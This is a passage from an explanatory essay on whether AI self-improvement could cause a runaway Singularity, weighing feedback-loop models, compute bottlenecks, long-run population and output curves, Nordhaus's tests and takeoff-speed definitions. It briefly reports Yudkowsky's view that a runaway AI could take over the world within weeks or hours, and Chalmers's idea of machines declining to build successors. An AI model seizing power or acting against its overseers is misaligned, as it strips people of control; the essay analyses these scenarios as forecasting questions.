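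The ratio λ/β, called the *return to research*, is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. A return above 1 corresponds to p above 1. The three curves in the table illustrate this if λ is 1. When β is 0.5, each doubling of all the research input so far quadruples the level of software, and p is 1.5. When β is 1, the level doubles. When β is 1.5, it rises by about 59%, and p is 0.5.

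Ideas get harder to find in all three examples, meaning that a research staff of fixed size keeps making discoveries but produces an ever lower percentage growth rate. Yet in one of them AI researchers still produce a runaway, because better software adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly observes that writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on earlier work, so progress could speed up even while each further improvement took more effort. Thorstad's objection is therefore incomplete until someone shows that difficulty grows faster than research effort.

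A software-only explosion, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays the same, is the most direct test of runaway self-improvement. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought call the software loop the classic scenario. A 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson examined past progress in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it was among the studies that found the feedback from existing algorithms to new ones too weak to sustain acceleration without other loops. A software-only explosion remains possible because the loop through AI researchers is one such loop.

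Davidson and three co-authors later worked out a general condition for runaway self-improvement when several loops operate at once. Because the loops reinforce one another, two that are each too weak to run away alone may do so together. Showing that each loop is too weak by itself is therefore not enough to rule out runaway self-improvement.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, by which they mean that growth would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or chips. This condition is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It also differs from full automation, since a company could automate all of its AI research and still see progress slow down.

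The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The estimate is about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72, or 15 points for a tenfold gain. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort, and the calculation has almost no direct evidence for it. Runaway self-improvement requires the product to exceed 1, so each point would have to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

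To compare this with experience, they looked at two Claude models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. More recently, in a survey for a different Claude model, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

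The true figure is probably below 9%. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it. Research also needs more than engineers' labour, so a fourfold gain in their productivity is a smaller gain for research as a whole. On the other hand, the value of a point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

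The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process of building a model grows tenfold. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23%. Their conclusion that feedback is not yet strong enough is a reasonable best guess, but different inputs could reverse or strengthen it.

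*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It does not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether something other than ideas runs short

Thorstad's next objection is that research has bottlenecks. The most disputed one in AI is computing power for experiments. AI companies test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

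How serious this would be depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Let L be research labour and E computing power for experiments, and let both count equally. A common formula for research output R is then

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Start with L and E at 1, and multiply labour by a thousand without adding any chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, research output does not even double. If it is 2, output rises about 266-fold. Economists call the two inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

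Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that accounted for the size of the leading AI models. Which result is right matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, and seems to depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. If lessons from small AI models carry over to large ones, researchers can learn a lot with few chips. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to choose between the two results.

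A software-only explosion might also stall if better algorithms are of little use without more computing power for training. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic progress helped mostly at large scale. But companies may have found large-scale methods because they kept buying chips and had no reason to look for anything else. With a fixed stock of chips, they might search for methods that work better in small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. This is plausible, though nobody has seen a leading company in that position.

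Defenders can also answer that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That loop relieves the shortage, but no faster than people can build data centres and power supplies, and local opposition can block construction. Such opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

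Human labour could limit the pace of AI research even if AI labour were abundant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, all of which contribute to the result and some of which only people can do. Better software can give more AI work per chip, or it can shrink the set of tasks that need a person. The first kind of improvement can speed up research only to a limited extent. Suppose that every task is indispensable and a tenth of them require people. Unlimited AI labour on the rest would free people to concentrate on that tenth, which would make research only about ten times faster. For growth to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that require people has to keep shrinking. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers but not whether runaway growth would follow.

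Adding researchers may also speed up discovery less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. In Jones's model, λ represents this effect. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), makes this objection in its title. This is an argument for delay, and whether it also counts against the runaway depends on β.

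AI agents may run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that help pick apples and take the low-hanging ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human work, and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to work on the task, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap gains at first but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars.

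The test supports the apple-picking idea, but it was hard for the agents because they started from the contest's 78th record, after people had already found most of the easy gains. The published curve of spending against results also comes from a single run.

If AI is much better at some parts of the work of improving AI than at others, the likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and that AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them. The total can fall by no more than half, however good AI gets at that process. Progress could accelerate for a while in a way that looks self-sustaining, then stop accelerating until AI learned to improve the other process.

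### Whether more intelligence means better design

Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, written for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, covers his objection that intelligence may not grow as fast as hardware. Computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades, while machines' performance on intellectual tasks has often improved only about linearly. If exponential growth in inputs produces only linear gains in intelligence, runaway self-improvement looks far-fetched.

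But Thorstad's comparison depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that any argument for an explosion will fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. On the Epoch index, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points, so growth in points is linear. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the score instead, and the same data then show very rapid exponential growth. Neither scale is the true one, and their threshold calculation gives the same result on both. The feedback loop depends on how much research each gain makes possible, whatever number we attach to the gain. Thorstad's comparison is a bigger problem for predictions that machines will be a thousand times as intelligent as humans, because those predictions need a scale on which "a thousand times" is meaningful.

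The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), also doubts that a self-improvement loop would occur. He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve one's ability to do it. A system may get better at translation, for example, without getting better at designing translation systems. This distinction challenges the proportionality thesis and the general claim that any kind of intelligence leads to more intelligence. It applies less clearly to current AI development, because companies are training models specifically to write code and run experiments, which are skills used to build the next model.

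Walsh also points out that speed is not intelligence, and like Vinge he uses the example of a dog that thinks very fast. He also objects that some computational problems grow exponentially harder with size. If solving a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only about 10 units larger, so even very fast growth in computing power brings slow progress on such problems. The defenders' best answer is that engineers rarely need exact solutions. Human researchers face the same mathematical limits, and they have improved AI a great deal by finding approximations that are good enough. It is not known how much better a machine's approximations could be, and complexity theory does not settle the question.

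### How far growth can run

Thorstad's remaining objection is that physical limits would stop the process. They certainly would at some point. Chalmers agrees that with finite energy nothing can improve forever, and that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. No real process follows the p = 1.5 curve to infinity, so what matters in practice is how far growth gets before a limit binds. With the same starting values as before, the time A takes to reach various ceilings is:

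| Ceiling on A | Years if p = 0.5 | Years if p = 1 | Years if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

If the ceiling is at 16, a runaway reaches it a little over a year sooner than ordinary exponential growth would, and few people outside the industry might notice the difference. If the ceiling is at 10,000, a runaway reaches it in two years instead of nine. The case for an explosion therefore requires p to start above 1 and stay there over a long stretch.

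Nobody knows how far self-improvement could go before reaching a limit. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. That is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't establish by how much. Some parts of the software have clear limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may still be able to improve much further.

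IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* discusses how big, long and fast a process must be to count as an explosion, and argues that Good was mainly concerned with how it begins. On that reading, growth that levels off well above human ability would still prove him right. This seems fair to Good, but the definition sets no minimum size or speed, so a fairly modest outcome could also fit his claim.

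The process could also stop before it reaches physical limits. Chalmers expected the most likely obstacles to be motivational, such as governments banning the research or machines deciding that building successors is not in their interest. He doubted that a ban could last indefinitely. The officers and cadets he spoke to at West Point thought the United States would not attempt one, because it would fear a rival developing the technology first.

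Even a runaway that met none of these limits might stay confined to a few fields. Chalmers noted that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, matters to other people only to the extent that the abilities they care about rise with it. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be concentrated in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can check answers quickly, while progress might stay slow where checking takes months or involves people. But they say a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn efficiently from experience, which could quickly spread the acceleration to every other field.

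## What long-run population and economic data show

Theory leaves open whether AI research could speed itself up enough to cause runaway progress. History offers a different kind of evidence, because for a long time, the more people there were, the faster their numbers rose. Several researchers have fitted curves to this record, and some of the curves reach infinity this century, the best known on 13 November 2026.

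### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

$$N = \frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

N is the number of people and t is the year. In 2000, for example, 2026.87 − t is 26.87. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.9 billion people. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so N grows without limit. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The date had a statistical error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

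The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and were interested in populations whose members can communicate. Crowding slows the population growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle because they compete, but people can cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at feeding itself and overcoming hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and estimated the strength of this effect from the data. The growth rate turned out to be almost exactly proportional to population, which gives dA/dt = k·Aᵖ with p at about 2. Each doubling then takes about half the time remaining before the final date.

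The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the date had become steadily easier to predict. Using the population estimates of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
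| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), with the 1958 figure interpolated. The 2023 figure is Yakovenko's, and the 2000 and 2020 figures are rounded standard estimates.

For more than thirty years after the article came out, the world held more people than the equation predicted, with an excess of about 13% in 1970. In 1987, *Science* published a piece by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The predicted population passed the actual one in the mid-1990s, and by 2020 it was more than three times as large.

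The actual population growth rate fell below the equation's rate in the 1970s, about twenty years before the actual total fell below the equation's total. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the equation's rate climbs from 1.6% to 2.4% a year, while the actual rate in Kremer's table fell from 2.0% to 1.8%. This fits the remark in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) that the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. A total can apparently stay above a runaway curve for decades after the process behind it has changed.

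Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated only 4% beyond their last data point in time, which they thought was modest, but their equation implies a tenfold increase in population between 1958 and 2020. The previous tenfold increase took from about the year 1000 to 1958. The equation also implies growth of 14% a year by 2020. The highest rate on record is about 2.1%, around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette.

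Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinite population his equation predicted. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and the article called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to just over two children. Families did become smaller, but without a worldwide mechanism. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the equation's failure to its lack of a limit on resources. That seems doubtful, because growth slowed while people were on the whole getting richer.

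### Refitting the curve

The physicist Yakovenko repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. A slightly more general version of the curve fits from 1700. The pattern that von Foerster and colleagues found was therefore real, and their date was close to the one that modern data give.

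But it does not cover two millennia. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially and took about three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up slowly until about 1700, when it suddenly became about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes this jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. His curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. This undermines the story about Elizabeth I, although he used other estimates and a somewhat different formula. Someone fitting his curve to the data of her time would have been off by about 1,100 years, because the data did not yet include the Industrial Revolution.

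After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The steep fall comes from Yakovenko's choice of a formula that is symmetrical around 2030, not from any decline in the data. His peak already looks too low, because the population in 2023 was only about 170 million below it, which is two or three years' growth at recent rates.

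The final date also depends heavily on choices that the data do not settle, and curves that closely match over the past can have final dates seventy years apart. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried final dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and all three gave decent fits with slightly different exponents. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100.

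### Why more people meant faster growth

The economist Kremer proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people go on to use it. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone in it can use them. Better technology in turn makes it possible to feed more people.

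In the simplest version of his model, Y is output, A is technology, N is population and g is each person's research productivity. The amount of land is fixed, so α (alpha) is below 1 and each extra worker adds less than the last:

$$Y = A\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,N$$

Kremer then adds Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person has fallen back to the level at which people just replace themselves. If α is two-thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income at that level. In general

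$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,N$$

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population, as in the doomsday equation. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.19% a year in the eleventh century, which began with 265 million people. That is 0.7% for each billion people. In the 1960s, which began with 3 billion, it grew by 2.0% a year, again 0.7% per billion. Growth followed this pattern less closely in the centuries between, and population stood still or shrank from 1200 to 1400, when the Mongol invasions and the Black Death struck. Around 4000 BCE the figure was about 10% per billion, so the proportionality breaks down in prehistory, unless the estimates are wrong.

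Many mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so another of Kremer's tests may be stronger evidence. He compared societies that had no contact with one another before modern times and found that those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. There are very few such societies, but this result does not depend on the shape of a curve.

The loop broke when rising output stopped leading to faster population growth. By the 1980s, population growth had fallen to 0.4% per billion people. Kremer argues that population cannot adjust instantly, so when technology improves fast enough, income per person starts to rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, and the extra output makes them richer instead of more numerous.

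Slower population growth may eventually slow the flow of new ideas. Kremer also considers Jones's model, in which ideas get harder to find. In that model, technology's long-run growth rate is n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate and φ measures how much existing technology helps research. If φ is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If population stops growing, that rate gradually falls towards zero.

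Alexander (2019) suggests in the blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that AI could restore the loop. Money cannot quickly produce more human researchers, because people decide how many children to have and those children take decades to train. But money can buy chips, and if AI can do research, chips can do the work of researchers. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has supported work on AI risk, similarly argues that ordinary growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace labour very effectively. In these models, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

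This is the best reason to think that population history bears on AI at all, but it does not show that growth in the repaired loop would run away. In Kremer's simple model, population growth keeps accelerating because research gets no harder as technology advances. Automated research, however, might meet diminishing returns or a shortage of experiments.

### The growth of world output

Output is closer than population to what the Singularity is supposed to transform. *Hyperbolic growth*, an undated essay, lists how long the world economy took to double since the year 0, based on estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong assembled:

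| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling took more than 20 years. The doublings look like hyperbolic growth only until 1975. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes population and output with hyperbolas, but its data stop in 1973, just before the slowdown. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts world economic growth in 2014 at 2.7%, which would double the economy every 26 years, and finds that growth is now roughly exponential.

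The table can be read as showing a single great acceleration that is now over. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a self-described semi-crank blog post, says the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution and had finished by the end of 1918. Doubling times did fall most sharply between 1765 and 1900. In the economist Robin Hanson's reading, which is more favourable to another acceleration, growth is steady for long periods and occasionally jumps to a much higher rate.

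Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated output with three such periods:

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculated that if the next jump is of similar size, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. He thought the change might come within a century. In a later version of the paper, he said the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

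Even "weakly" may overstate the support for this forecast, which rests on two or three earlier jumps. The forecast also depends on how the growth modes are combined. Hanson tried a second model, a sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well as his preferred one (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%). In that model, the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. In his preferred model, if the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the earlier modes, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

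The model also implies that the economy was still moving from the farming growth rate to the industrial one and would be halfway there in 2020. Hanson's formula puts growth at about 5.5% a year at the halfway point and only slightly lower in 2014, but actual growth in 2014 was about half that. The world has not been approaching the six-year doubling time that Hanson still expected in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

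His general account of growth modes holds up better under this than his numbers do. He observed that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its speed and raises the growth rate of the whole economy. On this account, a booming industry such as AI would normally slow down. A new mode could also exist for some time without showing up in total output, because it would be too small at first.

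### Roodman's model

In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion, David Roodman described a weakness that all these fits share. If a model consists of a curve plus an error term, and doesn't specify how the errors behave, then every curve "fits", because the errors absorb whatever the curve gets wrong. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried to address this by making chance part of the growth process. In his model, the level of world output determines a range of probable growth rates for the next period, a random draw decides which one occurs, and the result becomes the starting point for the period after that. The model produces many possible futures, each with a probability.

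When the futures start from 2019 output, nearly all of them explode, half by 2047. Roodman called this implausible but did not think it discredited the approach. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappeared and an explosion could lead to a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends toward instability over the long term and that the range of credible futures is wide. This conclusion is much weaker than the 2047 date, but better supported.

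In a newer version, Roodman (2026) reports the same median year and says that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model had the amount of chance right, only about a fifth of them should fall in that band. The model seems to follow the broad path of history well but overstate the role of chance. The 2020 version had trouble with the stable growth of recent decades, the period that matters most for a forecast.

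More elaborate statistics cannot do much to make up for poor data. Hanson notes that DeLong estimated early output from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. The hyperbola in early output therefore largely repeats the one in population, so neither confirms the other. The population figures are also rough. Kremer's table gives 4 million people for 10,000 BCE, 5 million for 5000 BCE and 7 million for 4000 BCE, and an error of a million or two in any of these would greatly change the growth rates.

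A curve fitted to long-run data can show that growth is capable of feeding on itself and that this feedback can fail. Even with perfect data, it could not show what happens when machines take over the research, because people did the research in every century on record.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) what the economy should look like as a Singularity approaches. He used the word to mean a sharp acceleration of economic growth, with a threshold of 20% a year.

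In his analysis, fast progress in computing is not enough to make growth accelerate, because people cannot eat electronic output and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and these other things. If it is above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) accounts for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold the economy back and progress in computing eventually becomes irrelevant.

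He derived one test from consumer spending and six from production, and applied them to American data that ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending towards goods whose prices fall fast | Over 1929–2012, spending shifted slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
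| Capital takes a rising share of income | Its share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
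| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

The economy passed two of the seven tests. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, counts four failures out of six because it leaves out the one on consumer spending. For the two tests that the economy passed, Nordhaus extended the trends to the level at which growth takes off in his simulations. Capital's share of income would reach that level in about 2100, and information capital would take more than a century.

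Some economists and technologists reply that official figures miss the value of free digital services. Nordhaus thought the error was trivial. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy, and he assumed that the statistics understate productivity growth there by as much as 10 percentage points a year. The working paper puts the effect on the whole economy at 0.025% a year, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%, which is not trivial compared with productivity growth of 1.3%. Even this larger error would not be enough to support the case for a Singularity, because the missing growth would also have to be increasing quickly, and the two tests based on shares hardly depend on such measurements.

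The larger problem is that the tests might detect a Singularity late. In Nordhaus's simulation, information technology improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, yet growth takes about seventy years to go off the chart, and for much of that time an observer would see little change. His data also end before the large language models of the 2020s. The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic Singularity by the early 2010s, but they cannot rule out one that begins in a few AI laboratories. Someone should run them again on current data.

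### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil draws on a much wider set of data for his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that each stage of evolution or technology supplies tools for the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. He supports this partly with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life through language and farming to the computer, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present.

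Critics object that people who compile such lists choose the milestones with hindsight. We remember more about recent times, and we count the telephone and the computer as separate events while grouping thousands of years of stone tools into one. Suppose someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, and they shrink toward the present. Someone using the same method in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking toward 1900. We should therefore expect shrinking gaps in a list of this kind whether or not change is accelerating. Population and output estimates have faults, but each series measures the same thing at different dates.

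The physicist Theodore Modis and others also object that single technologies follow S-shaped curves and level off. Kurzweil accepts this and answers that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. For computing he has been right so far. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to microchips. But this succession happened in one field, and no law guarantees the next replacement. The rest of the economy did not speed up with computing, since American productivity growth drifted slightly downwards over most of the same seventy years.

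## Gradual or sudden arrival, and what past technologies suggest

A technology can improve quickly while the economy around it changes slowly, as happened with computing. Anyone who forecasts a gradual or a sudden Singularity therefore has to say what they expect to be gradual or sudden.

People use "gradual" and "sudden" to answer at least four questions: how fast AI systems become more capable, how fast the economy changes as a result, whether the change starts in one laboratory or in thousands of firms, and how much warning everyone else gets. The answers can differ. A laboratory could improve its models steadily for years in private, and outsiders would see nothing until it released one. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call the subject of the first question "capabilities takeoff" and that of the second "impact takeoff". The AI safety researcher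 Paul Christiano is more concerned with the third question, and in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across the wider economy.

Progress can also become very fast without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines progress as discontinuous only if AI's abilities, or the rate at which they rise, suddenly jump. A single hyperbolic curve goes from very slow to very fast growth without such a jump. When Altman calls the Singularity "gentle", he is mostly describing how it feels, which depends on people's expectations as well as the speed.

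### Definitions of takeoff and the doubling test

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, points out that people rarely specify what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

Christiano proposed a test that uses economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In the same way, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The growth rates are:

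| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% (roughly today's rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. It involves four years of growth at about 19% a year, close to the 20% that Nordhaus chose as his threshold for an economic Singularity. Bostrom would call a takeoff of that length moderate. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow may therefore expect the same growth but define "slow" differently.

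AI Impacts asked whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be historically unprecedented. The doubling times in the essay *Hyperbolic growth* suggest that it would be, at least since the year 0. The largest drop between successive doubling times is from 600 years to 200, a factor of three, while Christiano's test for a slow takeoff allows a factor of four. A drop from 23 years to one would be far larger than any in that record, though the early figures are unreliable.

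The test can classify a takeoff as fast even if AI improves smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part starts very small, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it overtakes the rest. A comment on the essay, evidently by Christiano, calculates where the boundary lies if AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that the outputs of the two parts can be added together.

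Suppose that human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the economy has almost doubled since then. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling, making this barely a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do, and the economy has grown by only about 12% in the previous four years. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

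AI and people are often more productive together than apart, which would bring some of the growth forward. The commenter thought even a modest effect of this kind would slow takeoff significantly. Even so, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also suspected that people find a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly when they expect transformative AI in the 2020s rather than the 2030s. This makes sense because an earlier date leaves less time for a four-year doubling to come first.

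### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Most later arguments about takeoff go back to an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky helped found, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book describes the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, which the participants called "foom". According to Dai and Crowley in the same book, the two debated again in person in June 2011.

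Yudkowsky thought they could, and that the runaway might produce an AI able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each technology would be a starting point for the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

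Hanson's account of growth modes allowed for an economy that doubles every week or two. He disagreed with Yudkowsky more about how concentrated growth would be than about its speed, because he doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had refuted Hanson. He cited DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, its protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could do many text tasks without being trained for each one. He added that he had been wrong too, because events from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own predictions had.

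He seems right about generality, since today's leading systems are general models rather than separate tools for each field. But building them takes vast amounts of data and chips, and several companies have produced comparable models within months of each other. No project has yet left the others behind, which is what Hanson would have expected.
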